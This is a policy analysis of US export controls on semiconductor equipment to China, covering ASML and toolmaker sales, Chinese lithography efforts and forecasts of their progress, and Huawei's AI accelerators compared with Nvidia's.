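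Restricted companies could sometimes also buy openly from American suppliers. From 2021 to 2024, two of the five toolmakers filed 262 applications to supply SMIC or its affiliates. BIS approved 149 and denied 27. Most of the rest were still pending or had been returned without a decision. The committee thought the approved tools were very likely for making older kinds of chips.

### Immersion lithography

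According to the committee's figures, China bought 26 per cent of the immersion DUV machines that ASML sold in 2022, 45 per cent in 2023 and 70 per cent in 2024. It also bought most of ASML's dry DUV machines in 2023 and 2024. China's share of ASML's revenue was smaller than its share of units because its customers could not buy the much more expensive EUV machines. In 2024 China bought 59 per cent of all ASML's lithography machines but provided 36 per cent of its revenue.

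Orders from China for the restricted NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i dropped to zero in 2024, so the Dutch control stopped those sales. But orders for the closest substitute, ASML's own NXT:1980i, nearly tripled. Chipmakers can use the NXT:1980i to make chips of the 7-nanometre generation, which American rules treat as advanced, though apparently with lower yields and much less efficiently. A lawyer might say that the NXT:1980i fails the comparable quality criterion, but it may still be good enough for a government that only wants some 7-nanometre chips.

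It is harder to know what happened to the machines after delivery. Ball told the House subcommittee that Chinese companies either stockpiled them or diverted them to more advanced production lines. The Select Committee, which had the sales records, wrote more cautiously that China "could be" diverting the machines. A sales record usually identifies the customer, but it does not show whether the customer has installed the machine or which chips it is used to make.

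### Stockpiling and substitution

Stockpiling explains at least part of the surge. CSIS concluded that Chinese chipmakers had bought early because they expected stricter controls. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition tools, told investors that Chinese customers would probably soon buy less because they were struggling to "digest" what they had. A Lam executive also said customers in China were building up stocks. Some toolmakers told the Select Committee that part of the increase came from old Chinese orders, which they had the capacity to fill because customers elsewhere had cut their spending in 2023.

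A stockpile makes later sales figures difficult to interpret. Suppose Chinese factories need 100 etchers a year. They buy 180 a year for two years, which leaves them with 160 spares, and then buy only 20 a year for the next two years while they use up the spares. Foreign sales fall by almost 90 per cent even though no Chinese company has made any etchers. Someone looking only at sales might conclude that Chinese substitutes had arrived.

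Foreign sales to China have begun to fall. TrendForce's *Top Five Japanese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly See 10% China Sales Drop* (2026), citing Nikkei, reported the first decline in the five companies' combined sales to China, to ¥1.47 trillion in the year to March 2026. The article gives the fall as 10 per cent in one place and 12 per cent in another. Sales to China by the three companies that make wafer-processing tools, including Tokyo Electron, fell by nearly 20 per cent. China's share of ASML's sales also fell by 8 percentage points in a year, to 19 per cent in the first quarter of 2026.

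TrendForce attributed the decline to Chinese competitors. This explanation has some support, since chipmakers in China must now buy more than half of the equipment for new production lines from domestic companies. A general slump in Chinese chipmaking is unlikely to be the cause, because Japanese sales of testing equipment to China seem to have kept growing. But sales would also be likely to fall after two years of stockpiling. Data on sales of Chinese tools, and evidence that factories use them in regular production, would help distinguish the two explanations.

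Customs records can be even more misleading. Direct American exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell by more than 34 per cent to about $2 billion, according to index.vn's *China's imports of semiconductor manufacturing equipment rise from Southeast Asia*, a summary of a Nikkei Asia article. Yet Applied Materials, Lam and KLA earned nearly $19 billion from China in fiscal year 2025. Part of the difference is servicing and spare parts, but American companies also ship tools from factories in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, and these don't count as direct American exports.

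### The toolmakers' case

American toolmakers complain that controls binding only them shift sales to their rivals. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, a 2024 CSIS report by Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich, gives the fullest version of this complaint. Applied Materials and another American toolmaker, Onto Innovation, helped to fund the report. Its lead author, William Reinsch, defended the encryption controls as a Commerce official in the 1990s.

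Reinsch and colleagues accept the EUV control, because China cannot buy the machines from anyone else or quickly build its own. They object to broad American controls on tools with several suppliers. An average chip factory has about 1,200 tools, they write, and Chinese companies are replacing American ones with Japanese, European or Chinese equivalents. American companies can also lose sales of tools that remain legal to sell, because a factory manager who fears that next year's rules will cut off spare parts has a good reason to buy from Tokyo Electron now. American companies then have less money for research, while China loses little. They recommend joint controls with allies instead of further unilateral ones.

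The committee's figures for restricted buyers partly support this argument, but the wider sales records do not show a large shift to Japan. CSET found that American companies lost 4 percentage points of the world market for dry etching tools between 2019 and 2024. Japanese companies also lost share, while Chinese companies gained 9 points. In deposition tools, the American share hardly changed, while Japan lost about 5.5 points and China gained about as much. CSIS found that the three largest American toolmakers' revenue from China grew faster than their revenue elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figure is an estimate).

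These figures do not rule out lost sales. CSET's market shares are global, so losses in other countries could hide a Japanese gain in China, and American companies might have grown faster without the controls. But by 2024 Chinese companies were making the main gains in etching and deposition, and joint controls with Japan would not stop those gains.

The Select Committee agreed that the rules put American companies at a disadvantage, but it wanted to bring ASML and Tokyo Electron under the same restrictions. It proposed controls on every tool that can process 300-millimetre wafers, the size factories use for all advanced chips. BIS would approve a licence only if a Chinese company already made "a substantial quantity of a comparable tool". This exception is much like a foreign availability test, but a Japanese tool would no longer count as a substitute.

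## Lithography machines built in China

If Dutch and Japanese tools no longer counted as substitutes, an exporter arguing foreign availability would have to cite tools made by Chinese companies. Chinese companies already make a good number of etching and deposition tools, but the argument is much harder to make for lithography. The first Chinese immersion machines reportedly went into production only in 2026, and their maker has published nothing about how well they work.

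### How the machines print

A lithography machine shines light on a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. Its optics project a reduced image of the pattern onto a wafer coated with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. A separate machine called a track applies the photoresist beforehand and develops the pattern afterwards. A chip has dozens of layers, so each wafer goes through lithography many times.

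A standard formula gives the narrowest lines that the optics can print in a single exposure, for a regular pattern of equal lines and gaps:

width = k × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather. The factor k depends on the factory's methods and cannot fall below 0.25. An immersion machine uses light of 193 nanometres, and the water between its last lens and the wafer raises the numerical aperture from below 1 to 1.35. Its limit is therefore 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nanometres. A standard EUV machine has a smaller aperture of 0.33, but its light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so its limit is about 10 nanometres, though factories do not quite reach either limit.

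The light source of an immersion machine is a laser that excites a mixture of argon and fluorine gas (ArF). EUV light is much harder to make. A laser vaporises 50,000 droplets of tin a second, and the hot tin gives off the light, according to *The Lithography Loophole*, a report from the American Enterprise Institute.

The optics differ just as much. An immersion machine has glass lenses, but glass and even air absorb EUV light, so an EUV machine needs mirrors in a vacuum. A good EUV mirror reflects only about 70 per cent of the light, so less than 3 per cent is left after ten reflections. This is one reason the source has to be so powerful.

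The wafer stage carries the wafer under the light and lines up each new layer with the ones below it. Overlay is the error in this alignment. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps in the New China Lithography*, Nikon's first DUV machine, from 1988, eventually achieved an overlay of 100 nanometres, while ASML's NXT:2100i, released in 2022, achieves 1.5 nanometres. The stage must also be fast. ASML's best immersion machines expose 330 wafers an hour.

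The name "7-nanometre" refers to a generation of chip technology, not a measurement. The tightest metal lines on such a chip are about 20 nanometres wide, with gaps of the same size, well below what an immersion machine can print in a single exposure. Chipmakers therefore use multipatterning, which builds up one layer in several rounds. The simplest way is to print and etch every second line, then print the missing lines in the gaps. The second exposure must land within a few nanometres of the right place, so a machine with poor overlay cannot do it well.

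Another way relies more on deposition and etching. The factory prints a set of lines, covers them with a thin film, and etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the lines. It then removes the original lines, which leaves two narrow walls in place of each one. Repeating the process turns every original line into four.

The extra multipatterning steps take machine time and create more opportunities for defects. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* cites a published comparison in which part of a 7-nanometre process uses about 19 multipatterning masks without EUV, against about 10 for a similar process with EUV. The article also gives an estimate of 0.14 defects, presumably per square centimetre, for SMIC's 7-nanometre process. That is about double the figure for two processes at TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker.

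Defects lower yield more for larger chips. In the simplest model, the share of working chips is e^(−D × A), where D is the defect density and A is the chip's area. A phone chip of one square centimetre would have a yield of 87 per cent at SMIC's defect density and 93 per cent at half that density. For an AI chip of six square centimetres, the yields would be 43 and 66 per cent. Not all of SMIC's defects come from multipatterning, but the company's disadvantage is greatest for the large chips that AI companies want.

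### The immersion machines from Shanghai

On 27 July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai was making immersion machines, with about five planned for 2026 and roughly 20 for 2027. The first were to go to the contract chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong and the memory chipmaker CXMT. The next day Potkin (2026), writing for Reuters, named the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group.

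The Information's account came from two unnamed people, and the company's name from a single unnamed source. Aishengna has no website and did not answer questions. Company records support part of the story, though they contain nothing about the machines themselves. They show that two state-owned shareholders founded Aishengna in August 2023 with about $1 billion in capital, and that it shares an address with Yuliangsheng, a lithography start-up linked to Huawei. According to Potkin's source, Aishengna took in teams from Yuliangsheng and from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the oldest Chinese maker of lithography machines.

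Five machines a year is few to call "mass production", but Nikon, which has made immersion machines for many years, sold only 11 in its 2024 financial year and none in the first three quarters of the next. If Aishengna really builds 20 in 2027, it could well be the world's second-largest supplier by units, though very far behind ASML.

It is unclear how many machines have left the factory. Potkin wrote that deliveries would take place during 2026, but two days later DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered the first five. Either way, the chipmakers still had to test them.

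This testing, called qualification, determines whether the chipmaker can use a delivered machine in production. The chipmaker runs trial wafers, counts the defects and records how often the machine stops. It also checks that layers printed by the new machine line up with layers from the ASML machines next to it. SMIC began testing a Yuliangsheng machine in 2025, and the *Financial Times* reported that SMIC hoped to use the machine in production from 2027. A chipmaker can start a new machine on the least demanding layers of a chip, so a report that SMIC is "using" one would not show that the machine can print the difficult layers.

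Its capabilities are uncertain too, and as of August 2026 nobody had published its overlay accuracy or speed. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that the machine prints 28-nanometre-class chips in single exposures and could make 7-nanometre ones with multipatterning. The *Financial Times* compared the Yuliangsheng version with ASML's NXT:1950i, a design from about 2009. Potkin's source said that Aishengna's machine was still far from matching ASML's machines.

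### Parts from abroad

Even an excellent Chinese machine might depend on foreign parts. Tom's Hardware reported in its article on Aishengna that nobody knew how much Japanese equipment the machine contained, but it wrote in a later overview that many critical parts came from Japan and that supplier delays had limited 2026 output to about five machines. If the overview is right, parts already limit production more than assembly space does.

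The table shows the main suppliers of what a chipmaker needs for immersion lithography, based on figures in the Aishengna article. The track and the photoresist are separate from the lithography machine, but it cannot print a chip without them.

| Item | Main suppliers | Chinese substitute |
|---|---|---|
| ArF laser | Cymer (owned by ASML), Gigaphoton and Coherent, with over 80% together | A prototype for 90- and 65-nanometre-class machines |
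| Projection optics | Carl Zeiss SMT, ASML's only supplier | Probably none of the required quality |
| Track | Tokyo Electron, 89% in 2022 | Kingsemi, at the 28-nanometre class |
| ArF photoresist | Four Japanese companies, with 72.5% together | Under 1% of the type for immersion |

Qualification can take a long time, as the photoresist figures show. The Chinese company Nata Opto-electronic built a production line for ArF photoresist, and a customer approved its product in December 2020, but the company had sold little of it by 2024. A chipmaker that already has a reliable Japanese photoresist gains nothing by switching and could spoil thousands of wafers.

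Dependence on a foreign supplier can also give other governments a way to stop production of the machines. Japan could refuse export licences for parts far more easily than the United States could persuade China to close a factory. The duty to negotiate with supplying countries would therefore make some sense for a machine that uses foreign parts, though it makes little sense for a wholly Chinese one.

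### SMEE's claims

In November 2026 SMEE exhibited see-through models of two lithography machines at an import fair in Shanghai. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reported SMEE's claim that more than 90 per cent of the key components were Chinese. Both are dry machines, which work without water and use light of longer wavelengths than ArF lasers produce. One uses krypton fluoride (KrF) lasers and the other uses the "i-line" of mercury lamps. Chipmakers use such machines for older chips and for the coarser layers of newer ones, so the figure in the headline does not mean that China has nearly solved its lithography problem.

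*重大突破！我国新一代光刻机模型亮相* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 21世纪经济报道, gives SMEE's further claims that several machines were running at leading Chinese logic and memory chip factories, had processed more than ten million wafers, and were working over 92 per cent of the time. These claims are better evidence than a model at a fair because they concern production, but they all come from the seller.

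Six machines could also have reached ten million wafers in little more than a year if SMEE counted every exposure. A machine that exposes 200 wafers an hour and runs 92 per cent of the time handles 1.6 million a year. If SMEE counted finished wafers, it would have needed more machines, since each wafer is exposed several times.

SMEE's record is a reason for caution. It was founded in 2002 to build DUV machines, and its first KrF machine earned about $50 million before SMEE dropped it for lack of interest. In 2023 a shareholder announced that SMEE had a 28-nanometre machine but quickly deleted the post. In December 2025 the company won a government contract worth about $16 million for a KrF machine with an overlay of 15 nanometres, ten times that of the NXT:2100i. The contract suggests that SMEE's KrF machines exist and have at least one buyer.

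SMEE may have the strongest case for foreign availability of any Chinese lithography company, but its case covers the machines that matter least to the dispute. The Netherlands restricted exports of immersion machines in 2023. A Chinese KrF machine can free some ASML machines for harder work, but it cannot do that work itself.

### The EUV prototype and the 15-watt source

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a government project in Shenzhen had finished a prototype EUV machine early that year. The machine filled most of a factory floor. According to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026), which summarises the Reuters investigation, the prototype could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

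The prototype contains parts from older ASML machines and parts that intermediaries bought second-hand from ASML's suppliers. About 100 recent graduates were taking components apart to learn how to copy them. This is sensible for research, but it cannot supply factories with machines, because each one built this way uses up parts of a machine that somebody else made.

In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a prototype of one component of an EUV lithography machine, the light source, at a fair. The company said 90 per cent of its parts were Chinese. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) found a low-power source on the company's website, with an output above 15 watts and more than 100 hours of continuous operation, but could not confirm that it was the one on display. Staff at the fair thought mass production was three to five years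 away.

ASML's production sources deliver roughly 600 watts, 40 times as much as Langdao's 15. A machine that exposes 200 wafers an hour at 600 watts would expose five an hour at 15 watts, if light were its only limit. A hundred hours is only about four days, and a chip factory runs all year. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reportedly reached about 100 watts by another method, so Langdao's source is probably not the most powerful in China.

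In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) asked Korean specialists why a company would publicise such a modest result. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University thought China was telling the United States that controls would not stop it and should therefore be lifted. This is the foreign availability argument, made by the country subject to the controls instead of by an American exporter. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University pointed to domestic pressure on state-funded projects to show results.

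CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts* describes one such misleading claim. Officials in Hangzhou announced a machine that draws lines 8 nanometres wide with an electron beam, and Chinese media reported that the country had escaped its dependence on ASML. The line width may well be accurate, but an electron beam draws a pattern point by point, so the machine is far too slow to make chips in quantity. Line width without speed is a poor measure of a lithography machine, just as key length alone is a poor measure of an encryption program.

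Still, more may be happening than the weak announcements suggest. The public learned of the two most important machines from leaks. Aishengna had announced nothing, and the Shenzhen prototype stood in a high-security laboratory. The publicity went to a light source and some models, so the projects that most deserve attention may be unannounced ones.

### Etching and deposition

Chinese companies are much further ahead in the other main steps of chipmaking than in lithography. According to figures from the Chinese chip industry's association, cited by Tom's Hardware, domestic tools made up 35 per cent of Chinese factories' equipment purchases in 2025, up from about 10 per cent three years earlier. Their share passed 40 per cent in etching and deposition and reached 25 per cent in measurement. In lithography it was 18 per cent, and most of those machines were for older chips or for packaging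 finished ones.

Naura, the leading Chinese toolmaker, had revenue of 27.14 billion yuan in the first three quarters of 2025, up from 6.05 billion in all of 2020. The memory company YMTC bought about half of its equipment from American suppliers before the United States restricted it in 2022, and is now moving towards factories with mostly Chinese tools. YMTC's willingness to build a whole factory this way is fairly strong evidence that the tools are good, because it has to sell the chips they make.

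The purchase figures are weaker evidence, because some buyers were under government pressure and would presumably have chosen an American or Japanese tool without it. In March 2026 the heads of Naura and YMTC and a co-founder of SMIC jointly called the Chinese tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak".

Good etching and deposition tools also help make up for weak lithography, because multipatterning depends on them. But they cannot replace the exposure itself, so a control on lithography machines could still hold back a factory that had Chinese tools for every other step.

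### Forecasts from ASML's history

The most explicit forecast of Chinese lithography appeared in June 2026, a month before the news about Aishengna. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, by the research group AI Futures Project and a publication called The Substrate, predicts the large-scale commercial use of Chinese immersion machines that can make 7-nanometre chips and of Chinese EUV machines that can make 5-nanometre chips.

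The forecasters measured how long ASML or the whole industry took to get from an early stage to each milestone, and added that time to the year when China reached the same early stage. They did this for the industry as a whole and for particular machines, making an earlier and a later estimate each time.

| Milestone | Earlier development | Years | Chinese starting point | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
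| 7 nm DUV | First DUV research machine (1988) to 7 nm production (2018) | 30 | SMEE's founding (2002) | 2032 |
| 7 nm DUV | ASML's first KrF machine (1991) to 7 nm production (2018) | 27 | SMEE's first KrF machine (2011) | 2038 |
| 7 nm DUV | ASML's 2007 machines to the NXT:1980Di (2015) | 8 | Yuliangsheng's prototype (2025) | 2033 |
| 7 nm DUV | ASML's 2007 machines to 7 nm production (2018) | 11 | Yuliangsheng's prototype (2025) | 2036 |
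| 5 nm EUV | Western research consortium (1997) to 5 nm production (2020) | 23 | "Made in China 2025" plan (2015) | 2038 |
| 5 nm EUV | Western research consortium (1997) to 5 nm production (2020) | 23 | Serious Chinese effort (2021) | 2044 |
| 5 nm EUV | ASML's 2008 demonstration machine to 5 nm production (2020) | 12 | Shenzhen prototype (2025) | 2037 |
| 5 nm EUV | ASML's 2006 demonstration machine to 5 nm production (2020) | 14 | Shenzhen prototype (2025) | 2039 |

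The rows for DUV centre on about 2035. The forecasters call these dates base rates, a starting point that other evidence should move.

The method's great strength is that anyone can check it. Its main weakness is that it relies almost entirely on one company, ASML, so the range of dates reflects different ways of counting ASML's history rather than variation among toolmakers. The dates also depend heavily on the choice of starting point. If Yuliangsheng's prototype was closer to ASML's first immersion machine, from 2004, than to its 2007 machines, the product-level dates for DUV would be 2036 and 2039 instead of 2033 and 2036.

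The rows based on SMEE seem the weakest. Counting 30 years from the company's founding treats two decades of mostly failed work as steady progress. The rows based on machines are more persuasive because those machines exist.

SMIC already has a 7-nanometre process on ASML's machines, so a Chinese DUV machine would not need to wait for one to be developed. The base rates only partly capture this reason to expect DUV sooner. The 11 years from ASML's 2007 machines to 7-nanometre production include the time chipmakers took to develop the process, so the row ending in 2015, when ASML shipped a capable machine, is probably the fairer comparison.

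The AI Futures Project lists several other reasons for faster progress. Chinese engineers know which approaches failed, such as the xenon that ASML tried in its EUV source before settling on tin. They can hire former ASML employees, and people in the Shenzhen project said the prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without them. Chinese chipmakers might want more than 100 EUV machines a year, while ASML at first sold tens. AI systems can also help with the millions of lines of code in an EUV machine, and perhaps later with simulation and experiments. The forecasters are right to call the effect of AI a large source of uncertainty, because nothing in ASML's history resembles it.

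Progress could also be slower because China's suppliers and chipmakers have less experience than ASML's. ASML could rely on Zeiss for optics and Trumpf for lasers, both world leaders before EUV began, and it improved its machines in the factories of TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Chinese chipmakers have also preferred ASML's machines whenever they could get them, which deprives Chinese toolmakers of the practice they need. A single delay can hold up a whole machine, so weaker suppliers could easily cancel out the advantage of knowing ASML's route.

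### What the July news changed

Some readers thought Aishengna's machines had refuted the forecast within weeks. The *ChinaTechNews* article *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) compared the two and noted that the forecast was barely a month old.

The forecast and the July reports can easily both be true, because the forecast was about the large-scale commercial use of machines that make 7-nanometre chips, while the reports were about five 28-nanometre-class machines that three chipmakers were going to test. The forecasters also knew about the Yuliangsheng prototype and its maker's plan for mass production in 2027, and they expected the 2027 machine to resemble the NXT:1950i.

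If Aishengna had a machine equal to the NXT:1950i in 2026, it would be a year ahead of the forecast. ASML needed six years to get from that machine to the NXT:1980Di, and its customers needed nine to reach 7-nanometre production. The forecast's method applies the same intervals to Aishengna, which would give 2032 and 2035, each one year earlier than before.

The forecasters were partly to blame for the misreading. Their introduction gives the mid-2030s as the anchor for "immersion deep ultraviolet" without mentioning 7-nanometre chips, and they don't say how many machines count as "large-scale". If Aishengna delivers 20 machines in 2027 and they go into regular 28-nanometre production, this loose version of the claim will look wrong, although the precise version could still be right.

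The news counted against the more dismissive view that Chinese immersion machines existed only in rumours and deleted posts. It also suggested that three important chipmakers would accept the machines, and the AI Futures Project had named adoption by chipmakers as one of the most valuable signs to watch. The reports were modest evidence for an earlier date, but the results of the factory tests will be much better.

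### The estimates of September 2026

In September, analysts at the bank UBS estimated that China could produce immersion machines in high volume within two to five years (2028 to 2031). They thought China was unlikely to have EUV machines within a decade. François-Xavier Bouvignies of UBS wrote that Chinese companies seemed to be at "a similar stage to ASML in 2004" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*).

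UBS's dates for DUV are several years earlier than those in the June forecast, but they are for producing immersion machines, not for using them to make 7-nanometre chips. ASML shipped its first immersion machine in 2004 and its first successful line five years later, a gap that fits the upper end of UBS's range. Its customers did not reach 7-nanometre production until 2018. Adding the 14 years from 2004 to 2018 to a start in 2026 gives 2040, later than any of the dates for DUV in the June forecast.

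The two estimates for EUV agree fairly well. ASML began mass-producing EUV systems about 15 years after 2004, and the same interval from 2026 ends in 2041. But both estimates rely on comparing China with ASML, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. UBS also relied on a surge in Chinese patents, especially for lasers and light sources. Patents show which technologies engineers are working on, but not whether those technologies will run reliably in a factory.

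Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis was more optimistic about China in March 2026, predicting fully Chinese DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. ASML had EUV machines that would fit the second description from 2006 to 2019, so that prediction is less bold than it sounds.

Academics and executives in the Chinese industry suggested a plan, running to 2030, that aims for stable production of 14-nanometre chips and a trial run of a fully Chinese 7-nanometre line. Their proposal is perhaps more telling because people asking for government money have an incentive to promise a lot, yet they proposed only a trial at 7 nanometres.

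Forecasts cannot establish foreign availability, because the test is about what a country can get now. They are useful for estimating how many years a control is likely to last. A control on immersion lithography machines that works until 2035 may deserve different treatment from one that works until 2029, even if both would pass the test today.

### The machines and the four criteria

China's EUV machines do not meet the first criterion, availability in fact. No Chinese company has an EUV machine that prints chips, and the most optimistic official target is two years away. China still cannot buy ASML's EUV machines.

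The immersion machines come closer to meeting the test. Aishengna has reportedly built some, but an assessor would want proof from at least one chipmaker that a machine works, like the proof BIS found when it visited the foundry that had the Chinese etcher. Until then, the evidence is more like a catalogue entry than a completed purchase.

A state-owned company in Shanghai is a non-US source in the ordinary sense. An assessor would question this only if the company's imported parts were American or fell under American rules, and nobody has published a list of those parts. The parts matter more for how long the company could keep supplying machines than for whether it counts as a non-US source.

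The machines would probably fail a test of comparable quality. They seem to resemble an ASML design from about 2009, well behind the machines ASML sells today. The case would be closer under the 1979 law, which required only "sufficient" quality, since even a slow machine with mediocre overlay might make some 7-nanometre chips.

ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026 and to raise its capacity by 30 per cent in 2027. Aishengna's five machines would equal 4 per cent of ASML's output, and the 20 planned for 2027 would equal about 12 per cent. China alone may have received up to 90 DUV machines in a single year, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína több száz ASML-rendszert vásárolt az elmúlt években* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the Centre for Technology & Statecraft.

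Shilov (2026), in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, reports an estimate that China already has 343 of these machines, including 270 from ASML that can make 7-nanometre chips. Aishengna's 25 machines would add about 7 per cent to that number by the end of 2027. Replacing all 343 at 20 a year would take about 17 years.

This fleet wears out and is not a continuing supply, although an exporter could argue that it makes a control on new machines pointless. @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous writer on lithography, estimates in *Lithography War* that about 350 of the machines are in operation and asks what will happen to them if ASML has to stop providing parts and service. Chinese factories have prepared for this with independent engineers and grey-market parts. As Potkin notes, Chinese immersion machines would be an alternative if foreign governments restricted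 servicing further, so even a poor one could have some value as insurance.

Whether 25 machines are "sufficient" depends, as with the etchers, on whose needs count. CXMT expects to process about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. If each wafer needs 20 immersion exposures, and a Chinese machine can do 150 exposures an hour for 600 hours a month, CXMT alone would need 78 machines, about three times as many as Aishengna plans to have built by the end of 2027.

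Suppose that the armed forces want 50,000 large AI chips a year, that a wafer yields 24 working chips, and that each wafer needs 60 immersion exposures. That would take about 2,100 wafers and 125,000 exposures, which one machine could finish in about six weeks at the same speed. Nobody outside the Chinese factories knows whether Aishengna's machines can print 7-nanometre chips at that yield. If they can, the first five would already be more than enough to meet military need on the narrow reading.

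## Chinese AI accelerators: performance, output and market share

China does not yet have good lithography machines of its own, but its chipmakers can make AI accelerators with the hundreds of ASML machines they still have. The best-known Chinese accelerators are Huawei's Ascend chips, and SMIC now makes most of their processors. Chinese companies already use these chips in large numbers, so they clearly meet the first criterion of the foreign availability test, but their quality and quantity are disputed.

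### Huawei's chips and Nvidia's

Engineers measure an accelerator's computing speed in petaflops, or quadrillions of calculations a second. A chip can do more calculations a second if each number takes up fewer bits, so a petaflop figure means little without the number of bits, called the precision. Engineers measure memory by its size and its bandwidth, which is how much data it can deliver each second.

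Training a model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and so does prefill, the first stage of running one, when the chip processes the user's whole request at once. In the next stage, decode, the chip generates the answer piece by piece. It has to read much of the model from memory again for each piece, so memory bandwidth matters more.

Huawei sells its newest processor, the Ascend 950, with two kinds of memory. The 950PR has cheaper, slower memory and suits prefill, while the 950DT has faster memory for decode and training, according to *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a speech by one of Huawei's rotating chairmen. The table compares them with Nvidia's chips. The Huawei figures come from Xu and from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, and the Nvidia figures from the research group Epoch AI (2026) and Nvidia's specifications. A dash means the chip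 does not support that precision.

| Chip | Available from | 8-bit petaflops | 4-bit petaflops | Memory | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | Early 2025 | – | – | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 1 | 2 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1 | 2 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 2 | – | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | about 4.5 | 13.5 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |
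| Nvidia Rubin | Late 2026 | about 17 | 35 | 288 GB | 22 TB/s |

Industry analysts consider the 950 series roughly comparable to the H200 by some measures, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). The 950DT has slightly more memory than the H200 and five-sixths of its memory bandwidth, but does only half as much 8-bit arithmetic. It also has a 4-bit mode, which the H200 lacks, so a company whose model still works well with 4-bit numbers could get about the same amount of arithmetic from either chip. The 4-bit mode helps more with running models than with training them, because training usually needs higher precision. The 950PR, which Huawei has sold for longer, has only a third of the H200's memory bandwidth.

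Neither version is close to Nvidia's best chips. The B300 does almost seven times as much 4-bit arithmetic as a 950, and Rubin does 17.5 times as much. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, should be twice as fast as the 950. Huawei has moved the first version up from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If it arrives on time, Rubin's advantage will shrink to about nine times. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to be the first Ascend to come near the speed of Nvidia's B200, which dates from late 2024. That would put Huawei about four years behind.

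A weaker chip can still be a good substitute if it is cheap enough. Epoch AI assumed prices of $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300, which would give them the same bandwidth per dollar. But Huawei has quoted customers more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, according to a Reuters report summarised in China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). At that price, the 950DT offers about half the B300's bandwidth per dollar and less than a sixth of its 4-bit arithmetic per dollar.

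The Chinese chip closest to the H200 in raw arithmetic may come from the Beijing company Cambricon rather than Huawei. 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价* cites a brokerage report that Cambricon began mass-producing its 690 chip in early 2026. The brokerage said the 690 has 196 GB of memory and delivers more than 0.7 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, compared with about 1 petaflop for the H200. In September, Reuters described the 690 as unreleased, so these figures are less certain than Huawei's.

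### Connecting thousands of weaker chips

Huawei tries to compensate for weak chips by connecting more of them. A large model needs many accelerators at once, which constantly exchange results. A chip waiting for data does no useful work, so the connections matter almost as much as the chips.

Nvidia's Blackwell racks connect 72 chips with copper cable, and the chips can all send 0.9 terabytes a second each to the others at the same time. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs at 0.4 terabytes a second per chip, with optical links between its 16 racks. TechNode reported that Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 of its 910C systems by September 2026.

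The successor, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is to connect up to 8,192 950DTs in 160 cabinets. Xu said it would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's NVL144, which is a single rack of 72 Rubin chips (the name counts the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately). The SuperPoD would use about 114 times as many chips, so each Huawei chip would have about a seventeenth of the computing power of a Rubin chip. A customer free to buy from Nvidia could match the SuperPoD's stated computing power with seven racks.

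Communication also gets harder at this size. Huawei puts 64 chips in a rack, joins 16 racks into a pod of 1,024 chips and then joins eight pods. Neighbouring chips have fast, direct links, but data for a distant chip shares its route with other traffic. Huawei advertises 2 terabytes a second of bandwidth per chip, counting both directions. That figure is a chip's total bandwidth to the network, and its speed to any particular chip may be lower. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published the figures that would settle this, such as how fast one half of the system can send data to the other.

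The design suits "mixture of experts" models well. These consist of many smaller networks and use only a few for each piece of text. Spreading the networks over thousands of chips means each chip stores less, and the messages between them are tiny, so slow links do less harm. The SuperPoD could well perform better on such models than a comparison of single chips suggests. But there are few results from real use, and in October 2026 Huawei was still testing the 950DT version, according to 虎嗅网's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026).

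The extra chips and links use a lot of electricity. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a CloudMatrix 384 draws about 560 kilowatts, compared with about 145 for a Blackwell rack. The CloudMatrix does about 1.7 times as much 16-bit arithmetic but draws almost four times the power, so each calculation takes about 2.3 times as much energy.

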